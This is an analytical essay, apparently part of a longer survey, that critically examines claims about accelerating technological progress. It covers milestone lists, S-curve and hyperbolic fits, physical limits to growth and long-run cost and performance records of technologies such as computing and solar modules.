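Both lists show signs of such a habit. Modis's Renaissance milestone includes the printing press, the discovery of the New World, and the science of Galileo and Kepler, which together span about 160 years. The three latest milestones in his 2026 version all fall within 74 years. Panov's Neolithic revolution lasts 3,000 years, longer than the period from 800 BC to 1991, in which he counts six revolutions.

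The human viewpoint of Modis's list adds to the effect. The older part of the list follows the line of descent that leads to humans, so the first orangutans and the split between chimpanzees and humans each get a milestone, just as the first multicellular life does. Modis accepts that he describes the universe from a human point of view and ignores how complexity has developed elsewhere.

In an afterthought to the 2012 chapter, Modis also wrote that people know more about recent events than distant ones, and that this alone could explain why his milestones crowd together. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anybody would remember either one in a thousand years.

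Modis replies to his own objection in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He thinks that the greatest turning points are remembered even after 700,000 years. He adds that his forecasts depend mainly on events since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything that important. The second argument is a reasonable defence of the recent dates, but it doesn't address the lumping of older events into one. Also, if only the last five centuries count, the billions of years before them on his chart are no longer evidence for a law of acceleration.

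Lists of turning points made in earlier centuries could settle whether memory explains the pattern. If it does, the turning points in lists made in 1900 should converge near that year, with about one every 25 years around 1850. If change really followed Korotayev's hyperbola, the lists should show about one every 87 years around 1850. However, Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 is imaginary, and neither Modis nor Korotayev tested lists from earlier centuries. Schmidhuber criticized Kurzweil for the same omission, because all of Kurzweil's lists come from his contemporaries.

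### What two independent lists can prove

Korotayev shared some of these doubts. He had many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their milestones, and he took their work seriously only after his own analysis gave almost the same equation for both lists.

He checked carefully that neither man had copied the other. They had no source in common. Modis used works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were Russian and another nine were translations into Russian. The lists also differ a great deal. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few match. Only one entry, the origin of life four billion years ago, has more or less the same name and date in both.

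This is good evidence that the hyperbola is not one man's invention, but it could still come from a habit both men shared. Both looked back from about the same year, and both were interested in how humans came about. If everyone gives the distant past less detail, independent lists will agree on the curve for that reason alone.

The differences between the lists make this explanation more likely. The two compilers chose different events but arrived at the same spacing. If history had a definite set of great turning points, two careful compilers should mostly have found the same ones. Korotayev rightly takes the mismatch as proof that the lists are independent, but it also shows that the curve depends little on what happened.

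The two men were not quite as isolated as the lists of sources suggest. One of Panov's sources is a 1996 work by Kapitza, who also fitted a hyperbola to world population, so Panov could have met the idea of hyperbolic acceleration before he chose his events.

In another argument, Korotayev uses Alexey Fomin's calculations that world population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. This match does not establish that population growth and the turning points are part of one process, because a population on a hyperbola doubles whenever the time left before the singularity halves. Any list with regularly shrinking gaps and a similar singularity date will therefore show the match, even one shaped by a historian's memory.

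Population figures give the milestone lists modest support. The long acceleration in population growth doesn't depend on which events people find memorable, so some of the acceleration in the lists is probably real, at least for the human period. But this conclusion comes from the population figures, and the lists add little to it.

### Modis's forecasts of 2002

Modis reads the same kind of data as the top of a bell curve. He assumes that the importance of a milestone equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all his milestones are equally important, the change each one brings is

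change = importance/gap

With importance set to 1, what Modis calls complexity is just the pace. Assuming equal importance has odd consequences. In his 2026 list, the control of fire came 400,000 years before the next milestone, and the Internet came 28 years before artificial intelligence, so by this formula the Internet added about 14,000 times as much complexity as fire. The formula also cannot score a milestone until the next one arrives.

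In 2002 he fitted an exponential and the bell-shaped derivative of a logistic curve to the values for his first 27 milestones, plotted against milestone number. The bell curve peaked in the mid-1990s. It fitted slightly better, mostly because of the last point, and he admitted that this was a weak argument. The two curves gave very different forecasts, which he repeated in 2012.

| Milestone | Bell curve | Exponential |
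|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

If milestones had followed the exponential curve, one would have arrived every six days by 2022, and change would have become infinite less than a year later. In 2012 Modis saw no candidate for the milestone that the exponential predicted for 2009. In his 2022 paper he still saw none, although it had predicted five by then, and he concluded that the bell curve was right. He expected the 2033 milestone to be a cluster of achievements that might include artificial intelligence, robotics, bioengineering and a human mission to Mars.

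Three years later, Modis counted artificial intelligence as a milestone in its own right and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than the bell curve had predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential had. The bell curve did better. The exponential had also predicted four more milestones that Modis never saw, and it clearly failed by his count. But change still came faster than the bell curve had predicted.

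Modis also judged his own forecast. He decided that nothing after 1995 was important enough to count as a milestone until 2023. He dates milestones by when society begins to feel their impact, which leaves room for choice. If he had chosen 2012, when a neural network won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin, the last gap would be 17 years instead of 28.

### The peak in the 2026 list

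For the 2025 paper, Modis dropped all events before the control of fire and collected new data, for a total of 128 events. He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, and four scientists, two of them laureates, each suggested one or two additions. Another 25 events came from ChatGPT. He gave special weight to 56 events that his sources mentioned at least twice. A chatbot trained on published books and articles is likely to repeat well-known events, so its agreement with another source is not independent evidence that an event was important.

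The 56 events gave him 14 milestones, which he used again in Modis (2026), *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. The most recent gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The last is the shortest in the list, so the pace was still rising when the data ended. Modis instead stresses, correctly, that the gaps are shrinking more slowly than before. The gap after the Industrial Revolution was 64% shorter than the one before it, whereas the two 46-year gaps were equal and the last gap was 39% shorter than the second of them.

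He fitted this curve to the first 13 milestones, with x as the number of the milestone:

pace = Mα/[(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

The constants are M = 0.185, α = 0.81 and x₀ = 13.71. The bell therefore peaks between milestone 13, the Internet, and milestone 14, artificial intelligence. In the 2002 analysis, the peak was at the Internet. All 13 fitted points are on the rising side, so the falling side is entirely a forecast. Most of the rising side also provides little evidence about the peak. He says the early part of the curve is indistinguishable from an exponential, and the curve starts to bend only at milestone 9, the Renaissance. That leaves five gaps as evidence for a peak in a curve with three adjustable constants.

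Modis reports an R² of 0.98, but other curves can match the same gaps. One alternative is a plateau of the rate, in which the pace rises along an S-curve and then stays at its ceiling:

pace = 0.045/(1 + e^(−0.9(x − 11.6)))

It also has three constants. The table compares both curves with the gaps in his list, in milestones per century.

| Milestone | Pace in Modis's list | His bell curve | Plateau |
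|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Renaissance (1513) | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 10. Industrial Revolution (1800) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 11. Modern physics (1903) | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 12. Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor (1949) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 13. Internet, genome (1995) | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 14. Artificial intelligence (2023) | unknown | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 15. Next milestone | unknown | 2.9 | 4.3 |

The plateau curve's total squared error is more than a third lower than the bell curve's, so the list gives no particular support to a decline. The better fit doesn't prove that the pace will level off, because five gaps are too few to choose between such curves, and moving one date would change the result.

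Modis therefore needs a reason from outside the list to prefer the bell curve, and he draws one from an analogy with cream mixing into coffee. The cup is easy to describe when the cream sits on top and when everything has mixed, and it is most complex while the two are swirling together. He expects human society to pass through a similar middle stage. But a cup of coffee left alone is a closed system that moves toward equilibrium, whereas the Earth keeps receiving energy from the sun, and Modis himself describes the world behind his milestones as an open system.

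He also points out that the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997 in his fit. That is 23 to 25 years before his complexity curve peaks, about the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. He says this doesn't prove a causal link. Any two curves that each peak once have some gap between their peaks, and a different gap might have suggested a different explanation.

In 2026 he was more cautious than in 2002. He wrote that complexity "may be at a historical peak" and left open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. His bell curve predicts the next two milestones in 2050 and 2085, while the plateau curve predicts them in 2048 and 2071. Even someone who accepted every date on his list would have to wait until the 2070s to tell the two curves apart.

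## S-curves and the case for a peak in the rate of progress

Modis had to borrow his reason for expecting a decline from a cup of coffee, because his dates did not supply one. Other forecasters rely on a more general argument:

1. A process that feeds on its own results grows faster and faster until it meets a limit, and then it slows down.
2. Technology feeds on its own results, because people use existing tools and ideas to make new ones.
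3. Technology will therefore stop accelerating too.

Few people dispute the second premise, and Kurzweil's law starts from the same feedback. The first premise holds for bacteria, which cannot enlarge their dish, but people have often expanded the limits on their own growth. Irina Shestakova (2018), in *To the question of the limits of progress*, defends the argument but notes that Malthus was wrong to expect the food supply to grow only linearly, because genetics and chemistry later produced far better crops.

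Even if both premises are true, we can't infer from them when the acceleration will end, or whether progress will then continue at a constant speed, slow down or stop.

### A constant speed of progress

Shestakova expects the rate of progress, measured by the number of major changes in a person's lifetime, to stop rising soon but stay very high. A constant rate in this sense is exponential growth only if each change multiplies what people can do by the same factor.

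Her main analogy is an electrical circuit with a coil. When someone switches it on, the coil delays the current, which climbs to a steady value and stays there:

current = maximum × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

The time constant τ depends on the circuit. The current reaches 63% of its maximum after one time constant, 86% after two and 95% after three. Shestakova infers that the acceleration of progress should also end within two or three time constants. She thinks this will happen soon, because technology is changing quickly and so its time constant must be short.

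But the current in such a circuit never accelerates, because it rises fastest at the moment of switching on and more slowly after that. Shestakova also uses τ for a different measure, the time a growing quantity takes to multiply by 2.7. The number of times a logistic curve can multiply by 2.7 depends on how far below its ceiling it starts. It can do so fewer than five times from 1% of the ceiling, and about fourteen times from a millionth of the ceiling. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings of computer performance between the Second World War and 2001, which equals about 22 multiplications by 2.7.

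Her economic argument is stronger. Companies develop new products for profit, and a product needs time on the market to earn back its cost. If the next one arrives too soon, customers have neither the attention nor the money for it. She leaves the exact minimum interval between products to marketing experts but guesses that people can absorb at most several innovations a year.

The need to plan also slows progress, because an idea often takes years or decades to become a product, and investors will hold back if they can't predict what the market will look like by then. Shestakova makes an exception for military technology, because governments pay for it without expecting a profit, and civilian industry may benefit later. But armies also have budgets and need to plan.

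These brakes are plausible for consumer goods but apply less to improvements that customers never have to learn about, such as a cheaper way of making steel. Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect, since a company that fears a rival's next product may invest more. Shestakova doesn't measure how close any industry is to its limit.

### LePoire's nested curves

A plain logistic can't produce rising growth rates. David LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, solves this problem by combining it with a hyperbola. With y as the share of the ceiling reached so far, his equation is

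y' = k[y(1 − y)]²

The growth rate is ky(1 − y)², which is nearly ky while y is small, as in hyperbolic growth. The growth rate peaks when y is one third, and the increment peaks when y is one half. One equation therefore describes both a long acceleration and the slowdown after it.

World population provides a rough test of the formula. If the ceiling is the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion, the growth rate should have peaked when the population was 3.4 billion, in the mid-1960s, and the annual increase when it was 5.15 billion, in about 1989. Both dates are close to the real peaks. The growth rates fit less well. If k is large enough to produce the actual peak of 2.1% a year, the formula gives 1.6% for 1900, about twice the actual rate, and 0.4% for today, about half the actual rate.

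LePoire applies the pattern to the whole history of life. He distinguishes three phases by how living things stored and passed on information: in genes from 5 billion years ago, in brains from 5 million years ago, and in writing from 5,000 years ago. Each phase began about a thousand times closer to the present than the one before. He divides every phase into about six transitions, each roughly three times as fast as the last, and links each transition to a change in energy use.

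LePoire dates the start of each transition since the first cities to 5,000, 1,500, 500, 150 and 50 years ago, and the start of earlier ones to 1.5 billion, 500 million and 150 million years ago. He has clearly rounded these dates to fit his scheme, which he presents only as a possible way to organise history, so their regular spacing is not evidence for the scheme. The same problem arises with an evenly thinned list of milestones, which always yields a hyperbola.

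To project the future, he supposes that the turning point was the year 2000 and mirrors the past around it. This symmetry comes from his equation, in which y and 1 − y play the same role. There would then be roughly as much change in the twenty-first century as in the twentieth, and the next transitions on his list would come in about 2050, 2150 and 2500. He says it is unclear whether the pattern will continue.

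His evidence that large S-curves consist of smaller ones comes from fundamental physics. He grouped discoveries since Galileo into subfields, such as mechanics and electromagnetism, and found that each began slowly, sped up and then levelled off. Physics as a whole seemed to follow a larger S-curve with its midpoint in the 1920s, when physicists developed quantum mechanics. On this curve, string theory would be 50% complete in 2030 and 80% complete in 2090, and one more subfield would follow, reaching 80% completion in 2260.

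Calling a subfield half complete, however, requires knowing how many discoveries it will eventually contain. Historians can estimate that number for classical mechanics, but nobody can yet do so for string theory. LePoire gets his later dates by assuming that the slowdown in physics will mirror its earlier acceleration.

In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire suggests that the turning point depends on resources. Without coal and oil, the acceleration might have ended before it reached today's speed, and with easier access to energy it might have continued for another step. If he is right, forecasters can't predict the date of the turning point from the earlier part of the curve. He also sees advantages in a slower pace, since people would have more time to test new technology and their skills would stay useful for longer.

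### A finite stock of discoveries

Sandberg describes another possible cause of an S-curve, which is that the universe may be simple enough to contain only a finite number of useful facts. If new facts get harder to find as fewer remain, knowledge would follow the logistic equation and level off as it approached everything that anyone could ever know. The Singularity would then be the inflection point in a historically brief passage from almost no technology to the best technology possible.

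Korotayev defends a similar view in HSE University's interview *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*. He argues that the number of possible discoveries is limited because the universe contains a limited amount of matter, and that fundamental physics had its best years in the 1920s and 1930s.

A limited number of particles is a weak constraint, though, because people also make discoveries about how to combine them. They could run out of basic laws to discover long before they run out of things to invent. Living things, for example, build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid. A chain of only 100 amino acids can have about 10^130 different sequences, far more than there are atoms in the galaxy. Most of these sequences are useless, but nobody knows how many are useful.

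A finite stock of facts also doesn't guarantee the gradual slowdown of an S-curve, which depends on how the difficulty of finding facts rises as fewer remain. If researchers searched ever faster and the remaining facts were no harder to find, discovery could accelerate until almost nothing was left.

Sandberg himself doubts that any limit on knowledge, culture or value will matter soon. Physics limits how much information fits into a given space, but a one-kilogram object one metre across could in principle hold about 10^43 bits. He adds that other kinds of value might keep growing after knowledge reaches its limit.

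### How much room physics leaves

Limits on matter and energy are easier to calculate. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that people can reach in t years grows at most with the cube of t. That volume's annual growth rate is 3/t. Even if people set out today in every direction at the speed of light, their territory would be growing by 2% a year after 150 years, 1% after 300 years and 0.03% after 10,000 years. An economy that kept growing exponentially would have to get more and more out of every cubic metre.

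Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy.

Energy would run out sooner. According to the physics blog Do the Math, if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the sun's entire output in 1,350 years. The table converts these limits into doublings, assuming growth of 2% a year. The first row is based on the Earth intercepting about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light.

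| Limit | Doublings left | Years at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 14 | 480 |
| Energy use equals the sun's whole output | 45 | 1,600 |
| Energy use equals the output of 100 billion such stars | 81 | 2,800 |
| One of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy | 232 | 8,100 |

The third row is generous, because most of the galaxy's stars are too far away to reach in 2,800 years.

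Karnofsky wrote *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* to answer readers who objected that people could keep making life better without using more material. His original post allows that future technology might support several of today's economies per atom, but only by changing life far more than all of history has. In *This can't go on*, an online discussion of the post, a commenter who had written a paper on the question with Sandberg claims that physics limits value too, so even growth much slower than 2% can't continue for very long periods.

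So exponential growth has to end, but nothing here suggests that it will end soon. In Roodman's series, world output doubled only about 16 times between 10,000 BC and 2019. Energy use could still go through almost three times as many doublings before it reached the sun's total output.

These limits are also compatible with a Singularity. If the economy doubled every month, it would reach the last row of the table in less than 20 years. Karnofsky uses the limits to argue that the present is unusual. He thinks growth must eventually stagnate, explode or collapse, and he doesn't consider stagnation the most likely.

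### Why a ceiling is hard to see early

A nearer limit might still exist, but the table shows why it is difficult to see the curve bending towards it. The logistic starts at 1, has a ceiling of 100 and grows by 5% a year at first. The exponential, which grows by 4.6% a year, is the closest fit to the logistic over the first 80 years.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
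| 20 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 60 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| 80 | 35.5 | 38.6 |
| 100 | 60 | 94 |
| 120 | 80 | 230 |

The two curves stay within 9% of each other for 80 years, although by then the logistic has passed a third of its ceiling and its growth rate has fallen by a third. Nobody could tell which curve was right from a handful of measurements that may each be 10% off. Twenty years later, the exponential is more than 50% above the logistic.

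Fitting a logistic instead of an exponential doesn't remove the problem, because the data have to determine the ceiling. Alain Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured how well they do so. They simulated data from logistic curves, added errors, fitted new curves to the results and compared the ceilings, about 35,000 times in all. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling was within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. (Modis later gave the confidence as 95%.)

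This accuracy is good, but it comes halfway up the curve, when the increments are already at their peak, so the method is much better at confirming a peak than predicting one. The simulated data were also generated from logistic curves, so the 20% doesn't account for the possibility that a process follows some other curve.

Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that fitting programs tend to set the ceiling too low, because they flatten the curve as early as the data allow. To correct for this, he tries several fits and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, which he considered within the expected error.

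The forecast also depends on which quantity the S-curve is fitted to. Modis fitted one curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue, which implied that revenue would level off, and another to its cumulative revenue, which implied that quarterly revenue would rise and then fall. He favoured the second and thought Microsoft might be about halfway along it. But Microsoft's yearly revenue was more than five times as high in 2025 as in 2007, or more than three times as high after adjusting for inflation.

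Modis had allowed for an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became a different "species", and its move into cloud computing might qualify. But then the forecast holds only if nobody starts a new curve, and Kurzweil expects people to start new ones.

### When one S-curve follows another

Kurzweil accepts that every individual technology saturates. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he argues that as a technology approaches its limit, pressure grows to find a replacement. When engineers could not make vacuum tubes any smaller without losing the vacuum, they turned to transistors. He counts five such technologies in twentieth-century computing.

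He admits that transportation is at the top of its S-curve, and says that communication now meets many of the needs that once required travel. This is partly true, but it also limits his claim, because a successor does not appear in every field. He says exponential growth occurs specifically in the processing and movement of information. How much this speeds up technology as a whole depends on how far information can replace other things.

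Even an unbroken succession of S-curves doesn't have to add up to exponential growth. If each new technology raises the ceiling by a factor m, and D years pass between one technology and the next, then

average growth rate = ln(m)/D

The examples below start with a technology that has reached its ceiling of 10 and follow its next three successors.

| Pattern | Ceilings | Years for each | Average growth per year |
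|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 30, 30, 30 | 8%, 8%, 8% |
| Successors come sooner | 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 30, 15, 7.5 | 8%, 17%, 36% |
| Successors come later | 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 30, 60, 120 | 8%, 3.9%, 1.9% |
| Equal additions | 20, 30, 40 | 30, 30, 30 | 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.0% |

Growth holds steady only if each new technology multiplies the ceiling by the same factor as the last one, in the same time. If new technologies arrive at regular intervals but each adds only the same amount, growth slows. For growth to accelerate, the intervals must shorten or the multiples must grow. If the intervals keep halving, the sum of the S-curves reaches infinity after 60 years. If they shrink more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of the first interval and so on, growth accelerates without a finite-time singularity, much as in Kurzweil's double exponential.

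For progress to keep accelerating, new technologies must mature faster as well as arrive sooner. Modis found that S-curves follow each other most smoothly when the new one is 3% complete as the old one reaches 90%. If both curves rise equally fast, their midpoints are then separated by about 1.3 times the time each takes to climb from 10% to 90%. To halve the gap between midpoints and keep the same overlap, people would have to develop and adopt each technology in about half the time.

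Some evidence suggests that this has happened. Sandberg cites Meyer and Vallee, who found in 1975 that power, speed and manufacturing had grown faster than exponentially. In their account, smaller logistic curves for individual technologies added up to something like a hyperbola. They predicted that either gentle regulation or a catastrophe would end this growth.

A model of cities that Sandberg also discusses shows how hard such a succession can be to sustain. Larger cities produce more per person, so they grow faster and faster until they run short of resources and begin to collapse. A major innovation resets the process, but the larger the city is by then, the sooner it needs the next one. If output rises with the 1.2th power of population, for example, a city that has doubled in size has 13% less time before it needs another innovation. The model's inventors do not believe that a city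 could reach the singularity.

Shestakova's limit on how many innovations people can absorb would stop the intervals from shrinking further. If each innovation still brought the same percentage improvement, the growth rate would then level off at a rate that depended on the size of that improvement. Four innovations a year that each raised world output by 1% would mean growth of about 4%, close to the rate of recent decades. If each raised output by 5%, growth would be about 22% a year.

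## Long-run performance records of single technologies

Forecasters can rarely predict a limit to progress, but they can check whether individual technologies are improving faster than before. Engineers have recorded the speed of vehicles, the accuracy of clocks and the cost of a calculation for decades, and in some cases for centuries. These records don't depend on guesses about ancient populations or opinions about which events mattered. But the same improvement can look like acceleration, steady growth or slowing, depending on the unit used to measure it.

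### How units create and hide acceleration

Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, listed the lowest temperatures that laboratories had reached since 1860. Nothing can be colder than absolute zero, so progress measured in degrees almost stops after 1908. Lienhard instead measured progress by the reciprocal of the absolute temperature, minus the reciprocal for a warm room. This difference grows without limit as the temperature approaches absolute zero.

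| Year | Lowest temperature (kelvin) | Degrees below room temperature | Lienhard's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 233 | 65 | 0.0009 |
| 1877 | 82 | 216 | 0.009 |
| 1898 | 20 | 278 | 0.05 |
| 1908 | 4.2 | 294 | 0.23 |
| 1933 | 0.29 | 298 | 3.5 |

By his measure, the reciprocal of temperature, cooling improved by about 11% a year for three quarters of a century. He prefers this measure because it is more fundamental in thermodynamics. But measuring in degrees is equally correct, and by that measure the improvement levels off.

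Taking the reciprocal of a measure can also make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose a car needs 10 litres of fuel per 100 km and engineers cut this by one litre every year. In kilometres per litre, its fuel economy follows an exact hyperbola, rising from 10 to 11.1, 12.5 and 14.3 in the first three years, reaching 100 in the ninth and becoming infinite in the tenth.

One measure of a technology can approach a limit while others keep improving. The research group AI Impacts tracked how fast a short message could cross the Atlantic. The first telegraph cable, in 1858, brought as much progress as 2,085 years at the earlier rate. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which left little room for more jumps of that size, but engineers could still increase the amount of information a cable carries per second.

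*Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports that the kinetic energy of arrows, bolts, balls and bullets followed neither an exponential nor a superexponential trend over ten centuries. A composite measure of the same weapons grew superexponentially for about 800 years. However, the researchers used the historical data to decide how the composite should depend on each weapon feature. The trend is weak evidence about weapons if they chose the formula because it made the trend regular.

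Even the price of a simple unit can be an imperfect measure of progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, consider the price of a kilowatt-hour one of the better measures, yet cleaner and safer power stations cost more, so part of the improvement appears as a price rise. The price of a television set is a worse measure because the sets have improved so much.

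### The cost of computation since 1850

Computing has the most dramatic record. Its history includes clerks with pencils, mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and microchips, so a long-run price series needs a unit that applies to all of them. One solution is to use the price of a basic operation, such as an addition. Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* (2025) describes the ability to cover such different technologies as the method's main advantage.

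Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, used this method on more than 200 devices. His unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. Between 1850 and 2006, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after inflation. The hours of work needed to buy a calculation at the going wage fell by a factor of 73 trillion.

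Almost all of this happened after the Second World War. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan in four contests out of five. Nordhaus's yearly rates of price decline correspond to these doubling times:

| Period | Time for computations per dollar to double |
|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
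| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

The figure for the years before 1945 is uncertain. Another of his calculations gives gains of around 3% a year, about as fast as the whole economy. Either way, a statistical test places the break in 1944, although it cannot rule out the years on either side.

Kurzweil estimated that the doubling time for computing performance shrank steadily, from three years in the period before 1950 to one year by 2001. In Nordhaus's data, progress sped up sharply in the 1940s, slowed for three decades, and sped up sharply again in the 1980s. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown, and its exact timing depends on how he divided the data. Still, before progress sped up again, a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that computing was maturing.

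The tasks behind the series changed over time. Nordhaus measured early machines by addition alone and recent ones by benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that include scientific simulations. A benchmark contains only what the computers of its time can do, and he had almost no data on how much each task mattered to users. He thinks this makes his estimate too low, because nobody could have run today's programs at any price in 1900.

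Different benchmarks also give different rates of improvement. Nordhaus compared two of them on the same 30 personal computers, sold within 11 months of each other, and performance per dollar improved by 38% a year on one and 24% on the other. An error of this size hardly matters beside a factor of 7 trillion, but it matters when judging whether progress sped up in a particular decade.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that after they allowed for new types of chip and for cloud computing, the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. The latest change in the series is therefore a slowdown, even though chipmakers were putting more research into each new generation.

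### One rising curve or two steady rates

Nordhaus described the 1940s as a break between two regimes, but a single superexponential curve might describe the same history. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They used six measures: information stored per unit of volume, information sent per second, calculations per second, and the amount of each that a dollar buys. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. The team kept only records, meaning data points that beat every earlier one in the series.

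Their main formula is equivalent to dX/dt = gX^φ, which has a finite-time singularity whenever φ is above 1. In all six series φ was significantly above 1, so they rejected a single exponential (φ = 1), and doubling times had shrunk. The singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful.

Nagy and colleagues then tried an exponential whose rate changes once. They compared the curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. The new curve scored better than the hyperbola for five of the six measures, while Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola for four. The researchers considered all these differences too small to decide between the curves.

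The data show that progress in information technology sped up over the long run, but not whether it was still speeding up at the end. Hanson and Roodman ran into the same problem with world output. Nagy and colleagues add that the curve with one change of rate has little value for forecasting, because anyone who allows one change must expect others. The hyperbola does give a definite forecast, but that forecast must fail before the singularity.

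### Lienhard's acceleration between technologies

Lienhard suggested that progress could also accelerate because newer technologies start out improving faster than older ones, and each technology keeps its initial pace. He compared fourteen series, using an engineer's working life of thirty years as his unit of time. The table converts his results into doubling times.

| Technology and measure | Period | Doubling time (years) |
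|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 31 |
| Steam power, efficiency | 1742–1850 | 23 |
| Human flight, height | 1792–1961 | 21 |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 34 |
| Drilled wells, depth | 1841–1962 | 23 |
| Refrigeration, his measure of cold | 1860–1936 | 7 |
| Diving vehicles, depth | 1865–1960 | 17 |
| Electric light, light per watt | 1880–1960 | 11 |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 9 |
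| Radio, frequency | 1896–1960 | 2.1 |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–1957 | 3.1 |
| Particle accelerators, energy | 1930–1960 | 1.8 |
| Computers, bits per addition time | 1945–1970 | 0.8 |
| Microchips, components per chip | 1959–1976 | 1.0 |

The four technologies that began before the 1830s took 21 to 34 years to double in quality, roughly one working life. Among technologies that began later, the doubling time was about 2.8% shorter for each later starting year. Lienhard concluded that technological progress had begun to reinforce itself in the 1830s, and he linked this change to the rise of professional engineers and research laboratories.

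He predicted from the trend that a device invented in 1979 would improve about five-million-fold every decade. Solar cells provide a test, because they are not in his sample and were first put to practical use in 1958, on a satellite. By his formula, their performance per dollar should have doubled about every ten months. In Farmer and Lafond's figures, the price of a solar module fell by a factor of 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, which means a doubling every five years, six times slower than predicted. Nuclear electricity, which also dates from the 1950s, became more expensive.

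His choice of series probably explains some of the acceleration. Most of his fast technologies involve electronics, and he followed them only through their first decades, while his figure for clocks is an average over five centuries. The measured rates also depend on the units. His figure for computers, which he took from another paper, implies that performance grew by 150% a year, whereas Nordhaus estimates that computing power grew by roughly 50% to 60% a year between the 1940s and the 1960s.

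Lienhard's claim that each technology keeps its pace is also partly a matter of definition, because under his rules a change of pace can often count as the end of one technology or the start of another. He stopped counting a technology once physics prevented further improvement, and he treated a radical redesign as a new technology. Steam engines, for example, became about 2.5 times as efficient every thirty years until around 1850 and then fell behind that trend, so his rate for them covers only the earlier period.

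Land transport is better evidence for his view, because its speed kept doubling at about the same rate before and after the 1830s. Computing is evidence against it, because microprocessors have been in use since 1971, yet the doubling time of computations per dollar fell from 3.2 years to 0.9 years in the middle of that era.

### Most technologies improve slowly

Samples less dominated by electronics give different results. Farmer and Lafond collected 66 series of costs and prices for chemicals, energy, food, household goods, computer hardware and DNA sequencing. The typical cost fell by about 6% a year, a rate that halves it in roughly 12 years.

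| Technology | Change in cost |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | halved every 10 months |
| Hard disks | halved every 14 months |
| Transistors | halved every 17 months |
| Solar modules | halved every 7 years |
| Polystyrene | halved every 12 years |
| Milk (US) | halved every 35 years |
| Crude oil | no clear trend |
| Nuclear electricity | doubled every 5 years |

The distribution has a wide gap. In 61 of the 66 series, costs fell by 12% a year or less, or rose. The other five are transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing, whose costs all halved in less than two years. (These are logarithmic rates, which slightly exceed the ordinary percentage for fast declines.)

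*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) says Kurzweil models technology in general on the exponential progress of microchips, even though he expects each single technology to level off. Microchips are far from typical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* accepts that exponential trends are surprisingly common, but criticises popular books that extend them to almost everything. One of those books says that batteries have not improved exponentially because they are chemical devices. The chemical products in Farmer and Lafond's data do follow exponential trends, but slow ones.

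A far larger survey, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), reports an even wider spread. It divides the US patent system into 1,757 technologies and estimates that they improve by between 1.9% and 228.8% a year. Most of these rates are predicted from patterns in the patents. According to MIT News, researchers had measured performance directly in only 30 fields, which cover less than 15% of US patents. The survey is useful for ranking technologies, but it cannot test whether rates stay constant, because its method assigns each technology a single rate.

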